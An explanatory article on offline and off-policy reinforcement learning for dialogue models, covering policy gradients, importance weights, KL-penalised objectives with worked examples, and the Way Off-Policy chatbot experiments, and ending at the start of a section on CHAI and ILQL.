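# Offline and off-policy reinforcement learning for dialogue models and the use of sequence-level rewards

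## Conversation as a decision problem and the ways a reward can enter training

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a numerical score, the reward, that measures how well its actions turned out. In a dialogue model the actions are words. Training starts with a language model that already writes fluent text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and makes its high-reward replies more likely. Most developers generate new replies from the model, rate them with a scoring procedure, adjust the model, and then discard the replies. Offline and off-policy methods instead use dialogues that already exist, such as customer-service logs, people's conversations with an earlier chatbot, or text from a different model.

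The reward is often one number for a whole reply or a whole conversation (a sequence-level reward), which ordinary supervised training does not use. The usual form of supervised training, teacher forcing, trains the model to predict each next token of a reply that a human wrote. If the human agent wrote "Your refund is on its way", teacher forcing gives no credit for "We have just sent your money back". *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) gives this demand for an exact match as its reason to look for sequence-level objectives. A reward for the whole reply can score both replies equally, but on its own it cannot show which words led to the score.

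In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. They describe current practice as almost entirely on-policy, meaning that the model learns from samples it has just generated. On-policy training is hardest to sustain in dialogue with people because of how a conversation becomes a decision problem.

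### States, actions and the person on the other side

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the next state depends on the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards.

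*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) treats chat as a decision problem in which the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. The human is part of the environment. After the model finishes an utterance, the person responds, and the researchers compute the reward from that response. *CHAI* (2022), a system for bargaining over classified advertisements, instead treats the model's whole reply as the action. This reduces the number of decisions per conversation from several hundred to a handful, but the possible actions become every sentence the model could write, which are too many to enumerate. *CHAI* therefore has a language model propose a small pool of candidates.

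Within a single reply, the next state is the existing text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. In a conversation, the environment adds randomness at the end of each turn, because nobody can predict with certainty what the other person will write. The same reply can lead to a sale with one customer and a complaint from another.

A reply-level reward scores one reply given a fixed history. A conversation-level reward scores the whole conversation, for instance by whether the customer bought the product, so it also depends on everything the person said. This makes credit hard to assign, because if a ten-turn conversation ends well, any of the model's ten replies may be responsible, or none of them. The simplest solution is to give all ten the same score. Yang and colleagues note that most language-model training does something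 similar within a reply, with zero reward at every intermediate token, one reward at the end and the discount factor γ set to 1, so that each token gets the full final score. With γ below 1, the same scheme would favour short replies. Copying a conversation's score onto each of its replies produces numbers that look like reply-level rewards, but they reflect the rest of the conversation more than the reply's own effect.

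### Why learn from records

Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways of supplying training data. In on-policy training, the current policy collects the samples. In off-policy training, some or all of the samples come from a different policy, and classic versions add each new policy's samples to a growing store. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, collected once, and the new policy interacts with its environment only after training ends. The policy that produced the data, here called the logging policy, may be unknown.

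Offline training is clearly defined, but the boundary between on-policy and off-policy training is blurred. PPO and GRPO, the dominant algorithms in language-model training, take several update steps on each batch of samples, so the later steps use slightly stale data. Yang and colleagues still count both as on-policy because the model drifts little within one batch. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* and observe that training is rarely on-policy in practice, since separate machines generate samples while the model is being updated.

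The first reason to train on recorded dialogue is that new dialogue is expensive to collect. For a mathematics problem, a new sample takes one run of the model and a computer can check the answer, but a new sample of dialogue needs a person. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) argues that online methods need too many conversations to be affordable, and that a realistic simulator of human responses may be out of reach in rich dialogue settings. Records, by contrast, accumulate through ordinary use. Levine and colleagues give the example of a service that human operators already run, where developers need only store the interactions.

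Developers also want to test a model before releasing it. Jaques and colleagues cite the chatbot that Microsoft deleted in 2016, after it became offensive within 24 hours of talking to people online. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot learn new behavior from users during a conversation, and its developers can clean the data before training and test the finished policy before release. Researchers can also devise a new reward later, compute it on the recorded conversations and train again.

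Recorded conversations, however, contain only what somebody did. If no recorded reply handled an angry customer well, the data may not show how to do it. No algorithm can fix this, so Levine and colleagues assume that the data covers good behaviour and focus on a subtler problem. A better policy has to behave differently from the records, which leads to histories that the records do not cover. Levine and colleagues consider a dataset that lists the best action in every recorded state and a learner that errs with probability ε on states like those. Even then, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can also visit new states under its own policy and receive the best action there, the bound grows only as Hε. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, H²ε is 4 mistakes and Hε is 0.2. These are worst-case bounds, and mistakes may grow more slowly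 in real conversations, but an odd reply still takes the conversation somewhere unfamiliar, which makes the next reply more likely to be odd.

Comparisons on language models suggest the same, but not conclusively. Yang and colleagues report one study in which simple offline methods still brought useful gains on reasoning benchmarks. They also report a study by Lanchantin and colleagues in which online and partly online training beat purely offline training by a wide margin. Fresh samples were available in both studies. For a developer who cannot get them, the relevant comparison is between offline methods and supervised training on the same records.

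### The policy gradient and the importance weight

Write x for the history, y for a reply, r(x, y) for its reward and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives it. The aim is a high expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π

Nobody can differentiate a customer's satisfaction with respect to the weights of a neural network. The policy gradient gets round this. J is a sum over replies of π(y | x) · r(x, y), and only π depends on the weights. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

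∇J(π) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π

In practice, the algorithm samples a reply, computes the direction in weight space that makes the reply more probable, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Because log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the same reward multiplies each token's gradient. Implementations usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

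The formula holds only for replies that the current policy has drawn. For replies from a logging policy μ there is an exact correction:

E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π = E[(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) · r(x, y)], with y drawn from μ

The ratio π/μ is the importance weight, so a reply that the current policy would produce three times as often as the logging policy counts three times. Multiplying r · ∇ log π by the same ratio gives the policy gradient from old data.

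The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the model's probabilities for its own replies and the human's probabilities for the answers. If the same kind of people react in the same way to the same history, the human factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the identity and cancel, so no model of the human is needed. This leaves a product of one ratio per token, and its variance grows so quickly with length that practical algorithms have to truncate the product.

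The identity has two further conditions. The logging policy μ must give some probability to every reply that the new policy might produce, which is the coverage requirement again, and the developer must know μ. A company that kept its old chatbot can compute the probability of each logged reply, but replies typed by human agents have no recorded probabilities. For those replies, a developer must estimate μ with another model or choose a method that does not need it.

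### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Even a perfect correction would leave a problem in J itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or on several if they tie. They stress that this would happen even with unlimited exploration and a flawless reward. Any probability placed on a lower-scoring sequence reduces J.

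The usual remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, normally the pretrained or supervised model from which training began:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over replies drawn from π, of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure has to earn. For a single reply the best policy has a closed form:

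optimum(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive the result, we set the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. This gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and exponentiating gives the result. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a compact version of the proof.

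Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the reference model can reply in three ways. It can tell the customer to contact the carrier (A), give a tracking link (B), or look up the parcel and name the delivery day (C). The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
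| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products sum to 2.154, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.53, with a divergence of about 0.30 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), so the objective is 0.53 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.38. Always giving reply C would earn the full reward of 1, but the divergence would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the objective would be −0.15, lower than the unchanged model's 0.25. B is now the most likely reply, although C is the best, so a chatbot that always outputs its most probable reply would answer with the tracking link.

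We can check the importance-weight identity with the same numbers. If the reference model produced the records and the optimum is the current policy, the weights are 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43. The average of weight times reward over the records is 0.3 × 1.26 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.43 × 1 = 0.53, which is the expected reward of the current policy, computed without new samples.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The derivation, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, rewrites the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ optimum). The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the optimum. On this view, a developer separately chooses a target distribution and a way of approximating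 it. Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, because reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They concede that their account does not yet explain some experimental regularities and gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

Their claim that the penalty preserves the original model's diversity needs qualification. With β = 0.1, the optimum in the example gives reply C a probability of 98%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that under common settings, including weak regularisation, the target itself concentrates its probability, so an algorithm that reaches the target exactly still loses variety. Equal rewards do not add variety either. If B and C both earned a reward of 1, B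 would stay three times as likely as C at every value of β, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

A strong penalty also has drawbacks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty protects diversity when the base model is already capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat, and that it can hinder learning when the base model is weak. The formula shows why, since if the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million and A still had 0.6, β would have to fall to about 0.075 for the trained model to make C as likely as A.

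For a whole conversation, the closed form changes because the policy controls its own turns but not the person's. The reply's Q-value replaces the reward r(x, y). This is the total reward expected after the reply, averaged over how people may answer and, in the penalised problem, minus the later penalties. Q-values have to be estimated because logs do not contain them.

### What five kinds of update keep of the number

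A developer with recorded replies and their rewards can use the rewards for training in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the rewards' numerical information they preserve.

A reward can serve as a threshold that decides which samples enter ordinary supervised training. In the parcel example, a cut-off of 0.5 discards A and keeps B and C in their recorded proportions, so a model fitted to the remaining data gives B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, for an expected reward of 0.625. Filtering reduces the reward to one bit per sample, keep or discard. The data no longer show that C was twice as good as B, and A's failure affects the model only because A is left out. Le Roux and colleagues class this filtered fine-tuning as a special case of weighting in which every surviving sample has weight one. It is stable and takes little compute, but it discards most of the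 data when good replies are rare.

A comparison records only which of two replies is preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bradley-Terry model of human choices, in which the probability that people prefer one reply to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Under this model, C would beat B 62% of the time and A 73% of the time, so a large number of human judgements does carry information about the margin. A developer who already has scores and only marks the higher one as the winner loses that information, because "C over B" and "C over A" become the same kind of record. Rafailov and colleagues derive their training loss from the KL-regularised objective and describe it as implicitly optimising that objective. Le Roux and colleagues object that the loss does not directly maximise expected reward and that, with finitely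 many samples, it can improve while the probability of the preferred reply falls. Both claims can be true, because the derivation describes the optimum and training can behave this way before reaching it.

The reward can also serve as a label that the model conditions on. The developer adds the score, or a coarse version such as "high" or "low", to the model's input alongside the conversation history, trains on all the data, and requests a high score when the model is used. A fine enough label preserves all the information in the score, and bad replies remain useful as examples of what goes with a low score. But the training objective is still imitation, so it does not push the model towards higher reward. The preference for higher reward enters only when a high score is requested. Conversation-level scores also partly reflect luck, such as whether the customer was easy-going. The model therefore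 learns to associate high scores with how conversations with easy-going customers sound, although the requested score cannot control the next customer's temperament.

When the reward is used as a weight, it sets how much each recorded reply counts in training. Multiplying each reply's probability in the records by its reward gives 0 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 for B and 0.1 × 1 for C, so the fitted model produces B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.70. This method uses the size of the rewards, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding 10 to every reward makes the weights almost equal, which returns a policy close to the logging policy. The same change has no effect on the KL-regularised optimum, which depends only on differences between rewards. Exponential weights also depend only on these differences. If the records come from the reference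 model and each sample has weight exp(r/β), the best-fitting model is exactly the optimum in the table.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning resembles the policy gradient, which also multiplies ∇ log π by the reward. The two updates are the same at the first step, while the policy still equals the logging policy. After that, the policy gradient needs either new samples or importance weights. Without them, training on the fixed dataset settles on the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 above. If a developer could sample from that new policy and reweight by the reward again, the next round would give 0.43 and 0.57, and over many rounds the policy would approach always choosing C.

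Finally, the reward can be a target for value estimates. The developer trains a second model, or an extra output of the same model, to predict the Q-value of a reply. Levine and colleagues express the best attainable Q-value as the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Applying this rule repeatedly carries a reward from the end of a conversation back to earlier turns. It can also join the good opening of one recorded conversation to the good ending of another, if the two pass through similar states. *CHAI* then uses the estimates to choose among replies proposed by the language model. Using the reward as a target for value estimates keeps its magnitude and averages out some of the luck. However, the policy relies on predictions that can be badly wrong for replies absent from the data, an effect known as extrapolation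 error.

### In the objective, in the score, in people's judgement

There are three separate questions about such a system: whether the training objective contains the reward, whether training increases the reward the model receives in conversation, and whether people prefer the resulting model.

Training can fail to raise a reward even when the objective includes it. Jaques and colleagues trained one chatbot on users' upvotes and downvotes on individual replies, but it received no more upvotes than bots trained on other signals, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of votes. Training on filtered data or on comparisons alone can also raise a score that does not appear in the loss.

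A higher reward does not necessarily mean that people prefer the conversation. In the same experiments, the researchers rewarded positive sentiment and laughter from users as proxies for a good conversation. Policies with a KL penalty drew more of both than the supervised baseline did, but people rated the baseline's conversations higher in overall quality.

Human preference is also an imperfect measure. According to figures collected by Korbak and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on the better text 68% of the time in one well-known preference dataset and 72% in another. A reward model fitted to such labels inherits the disagreement, and what it rewards depends partly on who the annotators were. If a dialogue model scores higher under its own reward model, that therefore does not show that people prefer it. Showing that requires a new comparison by people, preferably the kind who will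 use the system.

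## Way Off-Policy: chatbots trained on recorded human reactions

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) introduced Way Off-Policy learning, and a 2020 study by the same MIT-based group tested it on more data. This method produced the chatbots whose users laughed more but rated them lower. Its name refers to how much the recorded conversations differ from what the model in training would produce. The recordings came from more than 40 chatbots with different architectures and training texts. The method combines Q-learning, which in principle can use data from any source, with a penalty for moving away from a pretrained language model.

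### A penalty first used on melodies

The penalty comes from earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its own melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. The researchers then froze one copy of the network as a reference and used reinforcement learning to train another to follow rules from a composition textbook, with a reward of −100 for each excessively repeated note. The objective also rewarded notes that were probable under the frozen copy.

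Excessive repetition nearly disappeared in all three variants of the algorithm, and listeners rated melodies from each variant significantly higher than those from the original network. A copy trained on the rules alone drifted so far from the original that the frozen network assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what notes chosen at random from the 38 possible ones would get.

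The penalty did not make up for a faulty reward. In a second experiment, the network generated strings of letters that encode molecules. It could score well by repeating the letter N or writing long chains of carbon atoms, until the researchers explicitly penalized both. The final model produced valid molecules 36% of the time, up from 30%, but its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though the reward included that score.

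### Why plain Q-learning fails on a fixed set of conversations

In Q-learning for dialogue, a network takes the conversation so far and outputs an estimated value for each of the 20,000 tokens that could come next. Training moves the estimate for a recorded token towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all tokens a′

Here s′ is the history after the recorded token, and the values on the right come from the target network, a slowly updated copy of the network. The maximum runs over all 20,000 tokens, but the records contain only one or a few continuations of s′, so for almost every token the network has to extrapolate from other histories.

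Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one agent chose the actions that generated the data. The agent that didn't choose them performed far worse in every trial. An agent trained on an expert's records instead soon learned to take actions the expert had never taken, because it had overestimated their value. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't try such an action and get the poor result that would correct its estimate.

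Taking the maximum also turns random errors into overestimates. Suppose that every action is worth 0 and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.4 with 8 actions, as in a typical video game, and about 4.0 with 20,000. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network's errors are not independent. The overestimate enters the target for the preceding token, and from there the target for the token before that.

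Jaques and colleagues found that plain Q-learning on the recorded chats, which they call Batch Q, produced a chatbot that asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The reward included half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

### Three changes to the update

The first remedy makes the value estimates pessimistic. Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each pass, so repeated passes over the same input give different estimates, which tend to vary more where the network has seen little data. The researchers ran the target network five times and used the lowest estimate. Suppose the five passes give estimates of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 for a familiar token, and 0.5, 1.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 5.0 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar token has the higher average, 2.4 against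 2.0, but the lower minimum, 0.5 against 1.8. An established alternative takes the minimum over separately trained networks, but this uses more memory, and it is unclear how to make the networks independent when they all start from the same pretrained weights.

The KL penalty does most of the work. In the notation of the previous section, dividing the penalised objective by β gives

E[r]/β − KL(π ‖ π₀)

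The log-probability of a sequence is a sum over its tokens, and the factors for the human's words cancel, as they do in the importance weight. The objective therefore becomes

E[ Σₜ ( rₜ/β + log π₀(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

where aₜ is the token chosen after history sₜ. A penalty on whole sequences has become an adjustment to the reward of each token. The term log π₀ favours words that the pretrained model finds likely. The term −log π, averaged over the policy's choices, is its entropy, and it favours variety. Jaques and colleagues set β, which they call c, to 2. At that setting, a token with a reference probability of 0.0001 must bring in 15.2 more units of reward than one with a probability of 0.2 to be equally attractive.

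The reference model represents ordinary conversation rather than the recorded exchanges. The researchers chose it because 45,000 exchanges are too few to learn which words are plausible in a given context. It protects against odd language, but a fluent reply missing from the data incurs little penalty, even though its estimated value may be wrong.

Finally, the method replaces the hard maximum with a soft one. Write Ψ(s, a) for the total adjusted reward expected after token a, leaving out the entropy term for a itself. The best policy in state s maximises the average of Ψ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The solution makes π(a | s) proportional to exp Ψ(s, a), and the value of the state is then log Σ exp Ψ(s, a). Putting this value into the target gives the Ψ-learning update:

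Ψ(s, a) = r/β + log π₀(a | s) + γ · log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′), summed over all tokens a′

If every reward is zero, the solution is Ψ = log π₀, and the policy is the pretrained model. Otherwise, the policy has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, with a long-run value in place of the immediate reward.

The reference probabilities inside Ψ reduce overestimation in the soft update. Jaques and colleagues argue that the reduction comes from avoiding a hard maximum over noisy values, but the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest term, so softness alone cannot lower an estimate. If G is Ψ minus log π₀, the last term becomes log Σ π₀ · exp G, a kind of average weighted by the reference model. Suppose sensible tokens share 99.9% of the reference probability and have G = 1, while one odd token has the remaining 0.1% and a wrongly inflated G of 4. A plain maximum over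 G gives the next state a value of 4, and the weighted version gives 1.02.

At the end of each chatbot reply, the program appends the recorded human answer to the conversation history, passes the result to the target network, and uses the network's estimates for the first token of the chatbot's next reply.

### Restricting the choice instead of penalising it

The main baseline was batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed to address extrapolation error. It trains a generative model of the recorded actions, samples candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It was designed for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. For dialogue, Jaques and colleagues dropped the adjustment step, sampled candidate tokens from the pretrained language model, and again took the minimum of several Q-value estimates made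 with dropout.

In this version, the language model limits which tokens the chatbot can choose, but its probabilities are not part of the Q-values. The researchers found that the Q-network drifted away from the pretrained model, and they blame this drift for the chatbot's near-random word choices. Sampling makes the problem worse because, if odd tokens hold 5% of the probability, ten draws include at least one of them 40% of the time, and an inflated Q-value is enough to get it chosen.

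A different adaptation might have done better. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) call the dialogue version naïve in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, although the acknowledgements of both Way Off-Policy papers thank Fujimoto for approving it. Their own version allows an action only if its estimated probability is more than 0.3 times that of the most likely action, and applies the same rule inside the training target. It beat the KL-controlled method on all nine Atari games they tried. The KL-controlled agent often started well, then collapsed as its value estimates diverged. Atari has no counterpart to a pretrained language model, so both methods had to learn their reference policy from the recorded data, and Fujimoto and colleagues did little tuning. Their result doesn't settle which approach is better for dialogue, but it shows that a KL penalty doesn't always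 prevent unstable Q-values.

### The recorded chats and the reward

The researchers put their chatbots on a website where anyone could talk to them and vote individual replies up or down. They collected 46,061 pairs of user input and chatbot reply, then removed one-character responses, profanity and invalid inputs, which left 45,179 pairs.

From the text they computed about 30 candidate rewards and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, a common measure of engagement, failed this test. The final reward for a reply was a weighted sum:

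| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's response | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's response ("ha", "lol") | 0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning between user input and reply | 0.15 |
| Word overlap between user input and reply | 0.15 |
| Chatbot asks a question | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment in the chatbot's reply | 0.10 |
| Little repetition within the reply | 0.15 |
| Little repetition across the conversation | 0.15 |

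The sentiment scores came from a network that predicts which of 64 emojis would accompany a text. The researchers set the reward weights by hand after trying three combinations. Only a fifth of the total weight goes to rewards that depend on how the person reacts, while half goes to rewards that depend only on the chatbot's text, which training can influence directly.

### Better reactions, lower ratings

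For the test, Jaques and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker talked to seven or eight chatbots for at least six turns and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35. "Human reward" in the table below measures the positive reactions a chatbot drew from users. The table gives human reward and votes as z-scores, or distances from the average in standard deviations.

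| Chatbot | Fluency | Diversity | Total rating | Votes | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained baseline, no reward training | 3.83 | 4.05 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Batch Q | 2.85 | 1.15 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 2.15 | 1.60 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.49 | 3.22 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| KL-control, hard maximum | 2.88 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
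| KL-control, Ψ-learning | 2.73 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Among the chatbots trained on the reward, the KL-controlled ones were clearly the best, and their lead in total ratings was statistically significant. The evidence for the other two remedies is weak. The dropout minimum raised the total rating by 0.68, well within the margin of error, and fluency fell, although the paper's text mentions a modest improvement. Ψ-learning received more positive reactions than the hard maximum but a slightly lower total rating.

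The best of these trained chatbots scored 3.85 points lower than the baseline, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Users' votes also favoured the baseline. The KL-controlled chatbots came out ahead only on the measure closest to their training reward, where Ψ-learning gained 0.29 standard deviations.

The appendix of the 2020 paper has a second set of ratings, whose baseline was a stronger model with extra training to track sentiment and meaning. This baseline scored 18.59, and the best chatbot trained from it scored 14.67. Human reward rose much less here, from −0.05 to 0.03, and Batch Q with the dropout minimum also reached 0.03. The trained chatbots' totals match those in the 2019 paper exactly, so this appears to be the original experiment with the baseline added. The 2019 table omitted the baseline, and Jaques and colleagues reported only in a footnote that training had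 improved the elicited reward but not the quality ratings.

### Repetition, scarce data and incomplete rewards

One of the 2020 paper's three explanations for the lower ratings is repetition. The gap to the baseline was widest in diversity, which accounted for 1.40 of the 3.85 points between the baseline and the best KL-controlled chatbot. In the transcripts, the trained chatbots did repeat themselves more, even though 30% of the reward's weight penalised repetition. A chatbot trained only to avoid repetition scored 15.48, the highest total of any trained chatbot in the main experiment and only 0.55 points below the baseline, well within the margin of error. This supports the explanation, although the chatbot's diversity rating was still 1.10 points below the baseline's.

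The researchers suspect that the repetition comes from having too little data, so that training concentrated on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the records. They never varied the amount of data alone, but the two studies can be roughly compared. The 2019 study used 14,232 exchanges, and its best chatbot fell 3.92 points short of its baseline. The other study used three times as many exchanges, and the shortfall was 3.85 points. The comparison is not conclusive because the baseline and the reward also changed, but it gives no sign that moderately more data would have closed the gap.

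The third explanation is that the rewards capture only part of what makes a good conversation. The researchers also used Ψ-learning to train eight chatbots on one reward signal each, and all eight scored higher (12.05 to 15.48) than the Ψ-learning chatbot trained on the combined reward (11.30). The margins of error are about two points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. These results are some indirect evidence against the third explanation, because if missing components were the main problem, we would expect a broader reward to do better than a narrow one. Perhaps the combined reward pulled the policy further from the pretrained model.

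One of the eight chatbots was trained on the manual votes, and six of the other seven received more upvotes than it did. Because votes were rare, most replies had a vote score of zero whether people liked them or not. A Q-network can fit such data fairly well by predicting zero everywhere, and with zero reward the KL-controlled policy is the pretrained model. The few votes are also spread over conversation histories that will rarely recur word for word. Sentiment, by contrast, can be scored for every exchange. The chatbot trained on user sentiment received the highest quality rating of the eight, 2.60, but the vote-trained one was close behind at 2.53, so denser feedback did not clearly improve how people rated the chatbot.

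### What the training optimised

Way Off-Policy learning uses the reward's numerical value in the training objective, unlike filtering or preference optimisation. However, the reward is mostly based on single turns. One component, with 15% of the weight, counts repeated words across the whole conversation. The rest of a reply's score depends on its own text, the user's input and the user's next response.

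Q-learning can in principle carry later rewards back to earlier turns, but the discounting in both studies largely prevented this. The published equations apply the discount factor at every token, and both studies used γ = 0.5, so a reward on the last token of a reply reaches the token ten places earlier at about a thousandth of its size. If the next reply is 15 tokens long, its reward reaches the end of the current reply at about 1/33,000 of its size. Even if the code assigned each reply's reward to every token in it, the next turn would influence only the last few tokens of the current one.

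The 2019 reward also included conversation length. In a conversation of N turns, reply n received γ^(N−n) · N, so with γ at 0.5, the ninth reply of a ten-turn conversation received 5 points and the fifth received 0.31. This formula rewards replies for being close to the end, whether or not they kept the person talking. The 2020 study dropped it and lists long-term conversation rewards as future work. The method increased a set of turn-by-turn reactions, but ratings of whole conversations went down.

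### The penalty after Way Off-Policy

The KL penalty had a much wider influence than the chatbots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adopted it at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, citing Jaques's work. They fitted a reward model to people's choices among texts, whereas Jaques and colleagues had inferred rewards from users' reactions. They then trained a version of GPT-2 on the reward r − β · log(π/π₀). The penalty kept the policy within the range of texts where the reward model was reliable. It also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the raters in the style experiments judged only style. It no longer had to protect Q-values from gaps in a fixed dataset, because the model generated new samples throughout training. People preferred the model trained for positive sentiment to the original 88% of the time.

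*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applies the same penalty at each token, relative to the supervised model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The human feedback chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the usual arrangement, with the reward given at the end of the reply and the penalty spread over its tokens. Some recent work on reasoning removes the penalty. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that the penalty reduces the loss of skills the model already had but can also hold back useful changes, and that replaying earlier successes works better at the same learning rate.

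Ziegler's group and the InstructGPT team both used PPO on fresh samples, so they did not need the method's Q-learning part. Q-learning from recorded dialogue continued in a smaller line of work that includes *CHAI*.

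## CHAI and Implicit Language Q-Learning: estimating value from recorded dialogue

Way Off-Policy learning discounted later rewards so steeply that they barely counted toward the previous turn. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also used Q-learning on recorded dialogue, but chose tasks where success is only known at the end, such as selling a bicycle or identifying a picture by asking questions about it. Their two main methods are CHAI, which chooses among whole replies, and Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which adjusts the probability of each token. Both use value estimates to assign credit for the outcome to earlier replies.

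### Joining parts of two conversations

Suppose a company gives its support agent 10 points for solving a customer's problem and deducts one point for every reply. Its records contain two conversations about a missing parcel:

| Reply | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for the order number | Apologise at length |
| 2 | Tell the customer to contact the carrier; the customer leaves | Ask what the parcel contained |
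| 3 | | Ask for the order number |
| 4 | | Look up the parcel and name the delivery day, which solves the problem |
| Total | −2 | 6 |

Q-learning works backwards from the end of the conversation. Once the customer has given the order number, telling them to contact the carrier is worth −1 and looking up the parcel is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so the best value at that point is 9. Asking for the order number at the start loses one point and leads there, so it is worth 8. Apologising first is worth only 6, because the agent takes three replies to reach the same point. An agent that follows these estimates asks for the number, looks up the parcel and scores 8, more than in either recorded conversation.

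Researchers call this stitching, and simpler methods don't do it. Filtering keeps the second conversation, so the model learns to apologise at length. Assigning each conversation's total reward to every reply in it has the same effect, because asking for the order number first gets −2 and apologising gets 6.

The calculation treats both conversations as passing through the same state, although their histories differ by an apology and a question. The network can combine them only if it assigns similar values to similar histories. One success is also weak evidence, because the second customer's parcel may have been easier to find.

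### CHAI: a value estimate picks the reply

*CHAI* puts the model in the role of a seller. The training data come from pairs of crowd workers who haggled in text over 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. Each side can send a message, make an offer, accept or reject. At the end, the seller receives a reward of ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation fails. Selling a $135 phone for $100 earns a reward of 7.4.

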